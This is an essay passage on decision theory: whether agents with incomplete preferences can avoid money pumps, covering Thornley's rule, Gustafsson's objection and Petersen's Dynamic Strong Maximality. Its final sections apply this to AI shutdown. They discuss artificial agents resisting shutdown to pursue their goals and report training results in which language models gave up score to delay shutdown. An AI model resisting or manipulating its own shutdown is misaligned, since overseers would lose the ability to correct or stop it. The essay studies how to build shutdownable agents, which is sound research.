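The two rules can differ on whether she may choose a compromise. Suppose a third job combines part-time legal work with a seat in a small ensemble, and each of her rankings puts it second. She doesn't prefer either of the other jobs to it, so Thornley's rule allows it. But no ranking puts it first, so a version of Caprice based on her rankings would exclude it. Thornley's rule seems better here, because it would be odd to forbid someone torn between two careers from choosing a job that combines them.

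### Gustafsson's objection

Thornley's rule resembles Gustafsson's Conservative Approach, under which an agent sticks to her plan unless she prefers not to. In the two-node tree, the two rules have the same implications for a job-seeker who turned down A to join the orchestra.

However, the Conservative Approach constrains her according to her plan, and Thornley's rule according to the options she gave up. Suppose she turned down A without any plan, just to keep her options open. The Conservative Approach then does not constrain her at node 2, but Thornley's rule still excludes A⁻. Now suppose she refuses the recruiter's first two offers, planning to keep A throughout. At node 3 the Conservative Approach requires her to refuse B, while Thornley's rule allows her to accept it. Thornley's rule therefore interferes less with her choices, and it also works for people who choose without a plan.

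Gustafsson's objection applies to both. At node 2, the job-seeker can no longer get anything she prefers to A⁻, so she has no reason at that node to rule it out. The same is true of B⁻ at node 4 of the longer pump.

Gustafsson and Thornley argued about this in 2023, in the comments on an online post by Thornley. In the post, Thornley criticised a popular argument that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will avoid choices that leave them needlessly worse off, and so will have preferences that fit Expected Utility Theory. He replied that such agents might have incomplete preferences and avoid the losses by following his rule.

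Gustafsson answered that Thornley's rule means giving up separability and adopting a form of resolute choice, which Gustafsson had argued against in his book. He added that the rule was his own Conservative Approach and "not a new idea". Thornley didn't claim that it was new, but he pointed out that the usual complaint about resolute choice is that it makes people act against their preferences, which his rule never does.

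Thornley also suggested that artificial agents might remember their past decisions better than people do, which would make the rule easier for them to follow. Gustafsson replied that even an agent who remembers perfectly well that she turned down A still needs a reason to let this affect her choice at node 2.

This reply seems right about memory, but it's less clear how much follows from her lacking a reason to exclude A⁻, since she also lacks a reason to exclude B. Gustafsson's objection counts against calling A⁻ a mistake, but not against passing it over.

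### Can avoiding the pump justify the rule?

The obvious argument for Thornley's rule is that it keeps people from losing money to money pumps. Gustafsson objected that this can't justify the rule on its own, because people can also avoid these losses by having complete preferences. To recommend the rule over completing one's preferences, one would have to assume that incomplete preferences are rational, which is the point in dispute.

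Thornley answered that this misplaces the burden of proof. The argument he was criticising starts from the claim that advanced agents avoid needless losses and concludes that their preferences will be complete. To show that the conclusion doesn't follow, he only has to describe a way of avoiding those losses with incomplete preferences, not show that it's the better way.

Thornley is right about that argument. But Gustafsson's own argument doesn't depend on the claim that completeness is the only way to avoid a loss. Gustafsson uses separability to show that choosing A⁻ at node 2 isn't irrational, and then concludes that turning down A was irrational. To resist this, a defender of the job-seeker has to explain why separability is false. The risk of losing $100 is a weak reason to reject it if she could also avoid the loss by ranking her options.

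The job-seeker could add that following the rule requires less of her than completing her preferences. To complete them, she would have to rank law against music, or value them so equally that $100 would decide between them. She has already thought the choice over and found nothing to justify either. She can follow the rule without giving up anything she cares about, so she has a good reason to adopt it before the offers begin.

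But as the toxin puzzle showed, a reason to adopt a policy may not be a reason to carry it out. If the job-seeker cares only about the work and the pay, she gains nothing by following the rule at node 2. Unlike the woman with the toxin, she loses nothing either, so it seems fine for her to follow it, but this doesn't show that she has to.

### Required, permitted or merely followed

Much of the disagreement between Gustafsson and Thornley comes from conflating three claims about the rule: that rationality requires the job-seeker to follow it, that rationality permits her to follow it, and that she does follow it, whether or not she ought to.

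If rationality requires her to follow the rule, then separability, a premise of Gustafsson's derivation, is false. In that case, her mistake in the losing series may have been choosing A⁻.

This requires a gap between what an agent prefers and what she is rationally permitted to choose. At node 2, she isn't permitted to choose A⁻, even though she prefers no available option to it. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley reaches a related conclusion from a puzzle about someone who must make a series of choices but can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari. He argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over time, and that the link between preference and rational permission is subtler than philosophers usually assume.

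If rationality permits her to follow the rule but doesn't require it, there is no conflict with separability, because B was acceptable at node 2 anyway, whatever her reason for picking it. But the permission doesn't block Gustafsson's argument. A⁻ is still acceptable at node 2 and B⁻ at node 4, which is all he needs to derive his rule of caution and apply it to the recruiter's offers.

If she merely follows the rule, this doesn't conflict with separability either, because separability is about what is rational, not what people do. Whether following the rule saves her from the recruiter depends on how she makes her earlier choices. If she predicts at node 1 that she will refuse B⁻ at node 4, and acts on this prediction, she refuses to pay and keeps her money. But Gustafsson would say she was irrational to refuse, just as the music lover was irrational to turn down A.

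For Thornley's purpose, it is enough that an agent follows the rule. He told Gustafsson that he was prepared to grant that an agent at node 2 has no reason to rule out A⁻. His claim was about what advanced artificial agents will do, not about what rationality requires. Predicting that they will have complete preferences requires a different premise from separability, namely that what they are disposed to choose at a node won't depend on branches they can no longer reach. Thornley doubts this premise because an agent could easily follow his rule and would gain by it.

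Gustafsson didn't see why artificial agents should be less likely than others to ignore the past. Thornley said that most people don't ignore it, and Gustafsson replied that many people may be irrational. But even if they are, the fact that most people let the past influence their choices, if true, is some evidence that other capable agents could too, although it isn't evidence about whether they should.

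So Thornley's claim that artificial agents may avoid these losses with incomplete preferences is compatible with Gustafsson's claim that the job-seeker is irrational. Defending the job-seeker requires the most demanding of the three claims, that she would be irrational to take A⁻.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

As it stands, Thornley's rule can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the orchestra draws lots after the job-seeker has turned down A, and she loses, so that only A⁻ is left. Since she likes A⁻ less than A, the rule would forbid her to take the only job she can get. Even with foresight, she could have prevented this only by avoiding the draw.

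In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the economist Sami Petersen avoids this problem with Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule that compares whole plans. It builds on strong maximality, a rule for single choices proposed by the philosopher Richard Bradley. To apply strong maximality, the agent strikes out every option that she likes less than another on the list. If she is indifferent between a remaining option and one she has struck out, she strikes out the remaining one too, and so on until nothing changes.

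Strong maximality is stricter than the more usual rule, maximality, which rules out an option only if the agent prefers another one. Suppose the job-seeker is also considering a government job, G. She is indifferent between G and A⁻, but hasn't managed to compare G with A. If all three jobs are available, maximality lets her choose G, since she doesn't prefer either of the others to it. Strong maximality rules G out because it is only as good to her as A⁻, and she prefers A to A⁻.

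Her preferences in this example aren't transitive. If they were, she would have to prefer A to G. Petersen doesn't assume transitivity, because some philosophers doubt that it holds for people with preferential gaps. He assumes only that preferences are strongly acyclic:

if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

Under this condition, if an agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, she never prefers the last option to the first. An agent's preferences satisfy the condition exactly when one could fill in the gaps in them to get a complete and transitive ranking. The job-seeker's preferences satisfy it, but the university candidate's don't.

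A plan is acceptable under Dynamic Strong Maximality if it meets two conditions:

- (a) The plan is strongly maximal among the plans that the agent can still follow.
- (b) None of the other plans that meet condition (a) was more choiceworthy than this one at an earlier point.

Petersen also summarises condition (b) by saying that no other such plan previously dominated this one. "Dominated" can't simply mean that the agent preferred the other plan, because the two-node tree leaves A⁻ and B at node 2, and the job-seeker never preferred B to A⁻. B was more choiceworthy at node 1 because it was acceptable then and A⁻ wasn't, since A was still available. At node 2 both meet condition (a), but only B meets condition (b), so she takes the orchestra job.

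The rule also gives sensible results when the orchestra draws lots. Suppose A, A⁻ and B again have the values 4, 3 and 10 on the ranking that favours music, and 10, 9 and 4 on the ranking that favours law.

The plan to move on and take B if she wins is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5 on the ranking that favours music and ½ × 4 + ½ × 9 = 6.5 on the one that favours law. It is better than signing for A on the first ranking and worse on the second, so both plans are acceptable. Moving on and taking A⁻ whatever happens is worse than A on both rankings, so if she wins the draw, she has to take B. If she loses, there is no better plan left to rule out A⁻, and she takes it.

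For the same reason, Petersen's rule still allows a choice after a mistake. Suppose the job-seeker carelessly turns down A when only A⁻ and A⁼ will follow. Thornley's rule then excludes both remaining options. Under Petersen's rule, neither the plan leading to A⁻ nor the plan leading to A⁼ was acceptable at the start, so condition (b) doesn't favor either, and she takes A⁻ because she prefers it to A⁼.

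### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if she is safe from both forcing and non-forcing money pumps. According to Petersen's main results, Dynamic Strong Maximality keeps an agent's judgments of her plans stable. A plan that is acceptable to her now will still be acceptable at the later nodes it leads through, and any continuation she accepts later belongs to a plan that was acceptable to her earlier. She therefore never ends up with an outcome that she would have rejected at the start.

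Suppose there are no chance events and the agent has reached a node by following a plan that was acceptable at the start.

1. That plan is still strongly maximal. It could become unacceptable only if something on the list counted against it, and the list has only become shorter.
2. It also meets condition (b), since no other plan can have been more choiceworthy than one that was already acceptable.
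3. Now take any plan that she can still follow but that wasn't acceptable at the start. Even if it has since become strongly maximal, the plan she has been following was more choiceworthy, so it fails condition (b).

The acceptable plans at the node are therefore exactly the plans through it that were acceptable at the start. In the two-node tree, A⁻ becomes strongly maximal when A is no longer available, but step 3 rules it out.

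Petersen doesn't take sides on how agents should make a series of choices, and gives results for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents separately.

| Style of choice | Without chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Invulnerable | Invulnerable if the probabilities don't depend on her plans |
| Sophisticated | Invulnerable | Invulnerable even if the probabilities depend on her plans |
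| Resolute | Invulnerable | Invulnerable |

The result for naive agents is perhaps the most surprising, since naive choice allowed the job-seeker to set off for the orchestra and end up with A⁻. With Petersen's rule, she can reconsider her plans at every node, as a naive agent does, but she takes into account how they compared when A was still available. No proof is needed for resolute agents, because they carry out a plan that was acceptable at the start. Unlike the others, they may have to act against a preference to carry it out.

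With chance events, the results depend on some assumptions. The agent must value a plan at a chance node by the probability-weighted average of what it would lead to, separately for each of her rankings. Her preferences between plans also mustn't change just because she has moved through the tree, which excludes the television viewer who wants a second episode once she has seen the first. The results don't support Frieda's preferences between lotteries either, because those preferences don't fit any such average. She would need another defence.

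For naive agents, the probability of an event also mustn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A fair draw meets this condition. The draw would violate it if the orchestra tried to guess which player would accept the job and favoured that player, because the job-seeker's chance of winning would then depend on what she would do if she won. Petersen shows that sophisticated agents who follow the rule remain consistent even in such cases, including puzzles where someone predicts an agent's choice and acts on the prediction.

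According to Petersen, no money pump without chance events can force a myopic agent to lose if her preferences are strongly acyclic and she applies strong maximality to each offer as it comes. This is consistent with Gustafsson's example, because his recruiter is certain to get the $100 only if the job-seeker looks ahead and follows the rule of caution. A myopic job-seeker would refuse the recruiter's first offer, because she prefers A to A⁻. She could still end up with B⁻ after refusing B, but her preferences wouldn't force her to.

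### Where strong maximality alone fails

Condition (b) may look unnecessary for sophisticated agents, who already look ahead. To deal with ties and gaps, Petersen uses a method from Rabinowicz. When an agent can't predict which of several acceptable options she would choose, she works through the tree once for each of them and then compares the results. This is enough in the two-node tree, where the method never recommends moving on and taking A⁻. She signs for A if she supposes that she would take A⁻, and she may sign for A or move on if she supposes that she would take B.

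But the method can fail in other trees if the agent uses only strong maximality. Suppose the job-seeker now prefers A⁻ to the government job G, and still hasn't managed to compare G with A. She can take G at once or move on to a choice between A and A⁻. She predicts that she would choose A over A⁻, so at node 1 she considers only G and A. She prefers neither to the other, so she may take G, even though she could have had A⁻, which she prefers to G.

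A⁻ drops out of her reasoning too early. She will never choose it, because it's worse than A, but it shows that G is unacceptable. Backward induction compares only the options that survive at each node, so it doesn't rule out G. When she compares all three plans together, strong maximality rules out A⁻ because of A, and G because of A⁻. Petersen's rule requires her to take into account that A was acceptable in this comparison and G wasn't, so she moves on and takes A.

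According to *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, the abstract of a 2024 talk by Petersen, ordinary maximality combined with backward induction has a similar problem, since it doesn't guarantee dynamic consistency even for agents with acyclic preferences. *Theory and Decision* has since accepted Petersen's paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

The failure in the example with G depends on the job-seeker's preferences not being transitive. If she prefers A to A⁻ and A⁻ to G, then by transitivity she prefers A to G, and backward induction leads her to A. Someone who thinks rational preferences must be transitive will therefore not find this example very troubling.

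### A tie-breaker

Petersen describes condition (b) as a partial tie-breaking rule. It applies only when several plans are strongly maximal, so it never requires an agent to choose something she likes less than another available option. The proofs show that an agent who breaks ties this way can keep her preferential gaps without ever losing money because of them.

As with Thornley's rule, whether Petersen's rule violates separability depends on whether agents must follow it. If they are free to use it as a tie-breaker but don't have to, it is compatible with separability, because A⁻ remains an acceptable choice at node 2. But then Gustafsson's four premises still imply that the job-seeker was irrational to turn down A. If agents must follow the rule, A⁻ is irrational at node 2, and separability is false.

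The proofs can't show which of these two readings is right, because they show only what happens to an agent who follows the rule. But they make Gustafsson's position harder to accept in one respect, because he has to say that the job-seeker was irrational to turn down A even if she always follows Petersen's rule, never acts against a preference, and can never end up with A⁻ when she could have had A.

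## Whether such rules make preferences complete in practice

A job-seeker who follows Thornley's rule or Petersen's never ends up with A⁻ when she could have had A. If she has turned down A and can then have A⁻ or B, she always takes B. Someone who saw her choices but didn't know her reasons couldn't distinguish her from a woman who preferred B to A⁻. So perhaps the rule protects her only by making her preferences complete in practice, which is what defenders of Completeness wanted.

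A reader raised this objection in the comments on Thornley's post, and he partly accepted it. After she turns down A, the gap between A⁻ and B no longer shows in her choices. The gap between A and B still does, because she has not turned down anything better than either, so she could take either job if both came up again. She would lose that choice only after turning down something she prefers to one of them, such as A⁺, the law job with $100 more. In general, Thornley said, an agent acts as if her preferences were complete once she has turned down such an option for every pair with a gap between them, which might take a very long time or never happen.

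### What a single path reveals

In the two-node tree, the job-seeker has two acceptable plans at the start. Her choices fit the complete ranking A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B if she signs for A, and a different complete ranking, B ≻ A ≻ A⁻, if she moves on and takes B. Her preferences don't determine in advance which path she will take.

If an agent knows the whole tree, then whatever outcome she reaches, someone who ranked that outcome above all others could have made the same choices. A single path through the tree therefore fits a complete ranking whether or not her preferences have gaps, so it isn't evidence either way.

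It takes several choices to reveal a gap. In a test that Thornley describes, the job-seeker chooses A over B, and then accepts an unexpected offer to swap A for B. If her preferences were complete and transitive, she would have to be indifferent between the two jobs, and so prefer A⁺ to B. But if someone offers her A⁺ for B, she may refuse. This is consistent with Thornley's rule, because she has never turned down anything she prefers to B. The test works only if the offers surprise her, because if she knew about them all along, she might have preferred B from the start and chosen A only as a step towards getting it.

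In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent may make, must make and does make. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that it prefers hay. In the same way, we can predict that the job-seeker will take B once she has turned down A. Petersen thinks this would be a problem only if repeated choices reduced the set of options she may choose, which he calls "trammelling".

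### A reason to fill the gaps in advance

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. Wentworth had earlier defended such agents, but Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, changed his mind. The main example is about two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and sometimes get the chance to swap it for another. They swap only if both prefer the new topping. These are their utilities:

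| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of pepperoni and mushroom. If they signed a contract giving up these two vetoes, the pair would have a complete ranking of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, from best to worst.

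This contract could be bad for David if the friends often get the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni but rarely mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing whether each friend gives up his veto, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged.

The job-seeker's two rankings are like two friends with vetoes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she will start with A⁻ and be able to swap it for B, and an 80% chance that she will start with B and be able to swap it for A. If she swaps only for something she prefers, she refuses in both cases. Now suppose that, before she knows which job she will start with, she decides always to swap A⁻ for B, and draws a number that gives her a 25% chance of being willing to swap B for A. Her chances change as follows:

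| | A⁻ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses every swap | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| She draws a number first | 0% | 80% | 20% |

She is as likely as before to end up in the orchestra, but when she doesn't, she now gets A instead of A⁻. Both of her rankings favour this change. But whichever number she draws, she then acts on a complete ranking, either A ≻ B ≻ A⁻ or B ≻ A ≻ A⁻.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an improvement of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third, at least if each relevant swap has some chance of coming up. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because an agent who can commit in advance has an incentive to complete them. A utility function can represent preferences that have no gaps of this kind.

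Wentworth and Lorell also point out that the argument works only if John and David have similar expectations about which swaps they will get. It also assumes that the two are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. A far-sighted trader might accept a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one later. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the combination makes sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution or machine learning, shapes the preferences of an agent who then trades short-sightedly.

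Thornley replies that if the job-seeker knows she could have a lottery she prefers, she can choose it without changing her preferences, and if she doesn't know, the lottery can't be her reason for changing them. A far-sighted designer could notice a preferred lottery that a short-sighted agent misses, but a designer who wanted the agent to have gaps in its preferences could also leave them in.

The first half of this seems right about the job-seeker, since she can draw her number, act on it for this series of swaps, and still have her gap the next time she compares two careers. Thornley's answer is weaker against the suggestion about machine learning, because a training process that rewards good results might fill the gaps in an agent's preferences even if its designers wanted to keep them.

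### Paying to complete one's preferences

In the comments, a reader tried to turn this argument into a money pump. Suppose the job-seeker can sign for A or move on to a choice between B and A⁺. Let q be the probability that she moves on, and p the probability that she then takes A⁺. Before she starts, someone offers to complete her preferences for a small fee. If she accepted, she would always move on, and would then take B with probability q(1 − p), the same overall probability as before.

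| | A | A⁺ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With her gap | 1 − q | qp | q(1 − p) |
| After completing her preferences | 0 | 1 − q(1 − p) | q(1 − p) |

If p and q are both one half, she starts with a 50% chance of A and a 25% chance each of A⁺ and B. After the change, she has a 75% chance of A⁺ and a 25% chance of B. In general, the change moves a probability of 1 − q from A to A⁺, so she should be willing to pay something for it.

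But this gives her a reason to pay only if q is less than 1. A far-sighted job-seeker who follows Thornley's rule always moves on, because she may get A⁺ that way and risks nothing worse than A. The reader later conceded that the pump doesn't work against her.

The case is harder if she doesn't know whether A⁺ will be available. Suppose there is an even chance that it will be, and that otherwise she has to take B. Suppose also that A is worth 10, A⁺ 11 and B 4 on the ranking that favours law, and that they are worth 4, 5 and 10 on the one that favours music. Moving on and taking A⁺ if she can is worth 7.5 on both rankings, which is less than A on the first and more than A on the second. She therefore has a gap between the two options and may sign for A.

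The reader objected that signing for A is still a dominated choice. If she moves on, she gets either A⁺, which she prefers to A, or B, which is no worse than A. Thornley replied that this runs together two relations between lotteries:

- X *dominates* Y if she likes the outcome of X at least as much as that of Y in every state of the world, and prefers it in some state.
- X *pseudodominates* Y if, in every state, she either likes the outcome of X at least as much or has a gap between the two outcomes, and she prefers the outcome of X in some state.

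Moving on only pseudodominates signing for A. Thornley thinks advanced agents will plausibly avoid dominated lotteries, but he sees no reason for them to avoid every pseudodominated one. If A⁺ turns out not to be available, A may be much better than B in a respect that the job-seeker cares about. Pseudodominance can also run in a circle, as four lotteries on the toss of a single coin show:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
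|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B⁻ | A⁺ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A⁻ | B⁺ |

B⁺ is the orchestra job with $100 more. Each lottery pseudodominates the next, and lottery 4 pseudodominates lottery 1. An agent who always preferred the pseudodominating lottery would have cyclic preferences.

Thornley's distinction justifies signing for A, but it doesn't justify every way of settling a gap. Suppose the job-seeker tosses a coin to decide between signing for A and moving on with the intention of taking B whatever happens. The toss is worth 7 on each ranking, the average of 10 and 4. Moving on and taking A⁺ if she can is worth 7.5 on both rankings, so she shouldn't toss this coin. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that an agent who settles her gaps at random can miss an improvement that all her rankings favour. But she can get this improvement by choosing a better plan, and she may still sign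 for A without a toss.

### Offers that nobody expected

Petersen discusses trammelling separately for agents who know their trees and agents who don't. For an agent who knows her tree, Dynamic Strong Maximality excludes only plans that were already unacceptable at the start, so the job-seeker loses no freedom when the rule excludes A⁻ at node 2. If she is unsure which offers will come but can assign them probabilities, the offers become chance events in the tree, and Petersen thinks the same reasoning applies. He describes this part of his answer as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

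Wentworth suspected that small decision trees hide the pressure towards completeness because they leave out most of the trades an agent might face in the real world. Petersen answered that his results hold for trees of any size.

His reasoning doesn't cover offers the agent had never thought of. Suppose the job-seeker thinks she is making a final choice between A and B, and joins the orchestra. A month later, the law firm unexpectedly offers her A⁻. She has a gap between A⁻ and B, and she didn't reject A⁻ at the start because it hadn't occurred to her. Petersen extends his rule to such cases by judging the old and new options as parts of one larger tree. Since she could have had A, the rule then requires her to refuse A⁻ and stay in the orchestra. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

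He proves some limits on how far it can go in trees without chance events. If a tree grows but no new outcomes appear, the agent loses no freedom. For example, if the law firm had surprised the job-seeker by offering A again, she could have accepted it. If new outcomes appear, she can still choose freely among options that are incomparable with one another, as long as she prefers nothing else to any of them.

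If the job-seeker could compare any two law jobs and any two orchestra jobs, but never a law job with an orchestra job, her options would form two of what Petersen calls comparability classes. Petersen shows that an agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. So the job-seeker could always choose freely between the best law job and the best orchestra job, however many offers she had received.

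This guarantee covers only the best option in each class. While the job-seeker is in the orchestra, turning down a law job rules out all worse ones. If she turns down A and later A⁺, she can no longer accept A. After turning down a few good offers, she may refuse almost every law job that is likely to come up, much like someone who prefers the orchestra.

The result about classes also doesn't apply to her as described so far. It assumes that if she can compare one option with a second, and the second with a third, she can compare the first with the third. But a law job that pays $700 more than A would be worth 17 on one of her rankings and 11 on the other, so she would prefer it to B. She can therefore compare this job with both A and B, although she can't compare A with B. The result applies only when no pay rise could make the incomparable options comparable.

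### Whether the completion happens at the start

Wentworth replied that Petersen's account of known trees "just frontloads all the trammelling". An agent who follows the rule picks one of the acceptable plans at the start and then acts as if she had a complete ranking that fits that plan. In his view, it matters little that nobody could have predicted which ranking it would be.

Another reader described such an agent as someone who rolls a die before each problem to select a complete ranking and then follows it to the end, which Thornley thought was roughly right. The description also shows why Wentworth's criticism matters. The job-seeker can follow a different ranking in each problem if the problems are separate, but if she treats her whole life as one tree, she rolls the die only once and follows the same ranking throughout.

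Suppose she has to choose between A and B for this year, and between A⁻ and B for next year. She knows about both choices now, and the value of the two years together is the sum of the value of each.

| This year, next year | Ranking that favours music | Ranking that favours law |
|---|---|---|
| A, A⁻ | 7 | 19 |
| A, B | 14 | 14 |
| B, A⁻ | 13 | 13 |
| B, B | 20 | 8 |

She could choose any of the four combinations if she considered each year separately, but if she considers both years together, she has to reject B followed by A⁻, because A followed by B is better on both rankings. Each of the three remaining plans, unlike the rejected one, fits a complete ranking of the jobs: A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, A ≻ B ≻ A⁻ or B ≻ A ≻ A⁻.

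So Wentworth is right that a job-seeker who plans her whole life in this way acts on a single ranking throughout, but Petersen is also right that three different rankings were open to her. Petersen's point seems more important for the debate about rationality, because completeness requires her to rank the two careers, and she can avoid a loss without having ranked them when she makes her plan.

What an agent actually does may matter more to someone who has to predict or control it. Another commenter described a choice between A and B where anyone who takes B can then swap it for A⁺. An agent that knows this has a reason to take B just to get A⁺. That is harmless for the job-seeker, who can spend a month in the orchestra to get a better law job, but it would be worrying if the gap was supposed to stop an agent from steering itself from one side to the other.

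### Agents that accept being shut down

Gaps of this kind matter to AI safety researchers because artificial agents might resist shutdown, since an agent can usually achieve more of its goals if it keeps running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses Thornley's earlier argument that many agents would therefore favour preventing shutdown. That argument assumes that agents have transitive preferences and use backward induction. Theorems of this type also assume that preferences are complete. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to violate completeness. They would have preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between courses that end at different times. Under some further conditions, such an agent would pursue its goals without giving anything up to make its shutdown earlier or later.

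The proposal fails if the gaps in the agent's preferences disappear as it makes more choices. Wentworth and Lorell thought their argument defeated the proposal, unless someone could find a way around it. Petersen's result about comparability classes fits the proposal better than it fits the job-seeker's case, because if the agent can compare any two courses of the same length and none of different lengths, each length forms its own class. But Petersen hasn't yet worked out how his rule would combine with Thornley's other conditions.

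The training method also bears on whether the gaps last. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) count an agent as preferring X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. In training, they put an agent in the same situation 32 times and reward it less for repeatedly choosing the same length. They prevent it from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before, so that it can't simply alternate between them. The agent learns to pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

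Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps, by contrast, requires an agent to remember what it has turned down. In one of the training examples, a language model writing a policy memo can finish at the default time with a score of 7 or 6, or ask for more time and score 10 or 8. Suppose it turns down running longer for 10, and then has to choose between finishing now with 7 and running longer for 8. Under Thornley's rule, it always finishes now, so by Cullen and colleagues' definition it prefers the shorter run. If it had instead turned down finishing with 7, and then had to choose between finishing with 6 and running longer for 8, it would always run longer. A model that forgot its earlier choices would keep choosing at random, but it might then turn down 10 and accept 8, just as the job-seeker might turn down A and accept A⁻.

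The published tests don't settle which of these a trained agent would do. A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On kinds of task that the models hadn't seen in training, their average probability of choosing the longer run fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% afterwards for Qwen, and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama. In a separate test, the models could accept a lower score at each possible shutdown time to make a later shutdown more likely. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. These results suggest a gap at a single moment, because the models make only one choice per prompt. Testing whether the gap lasts would require giving a series of offers like the recruiter's to a model that remembers its earlier choices.
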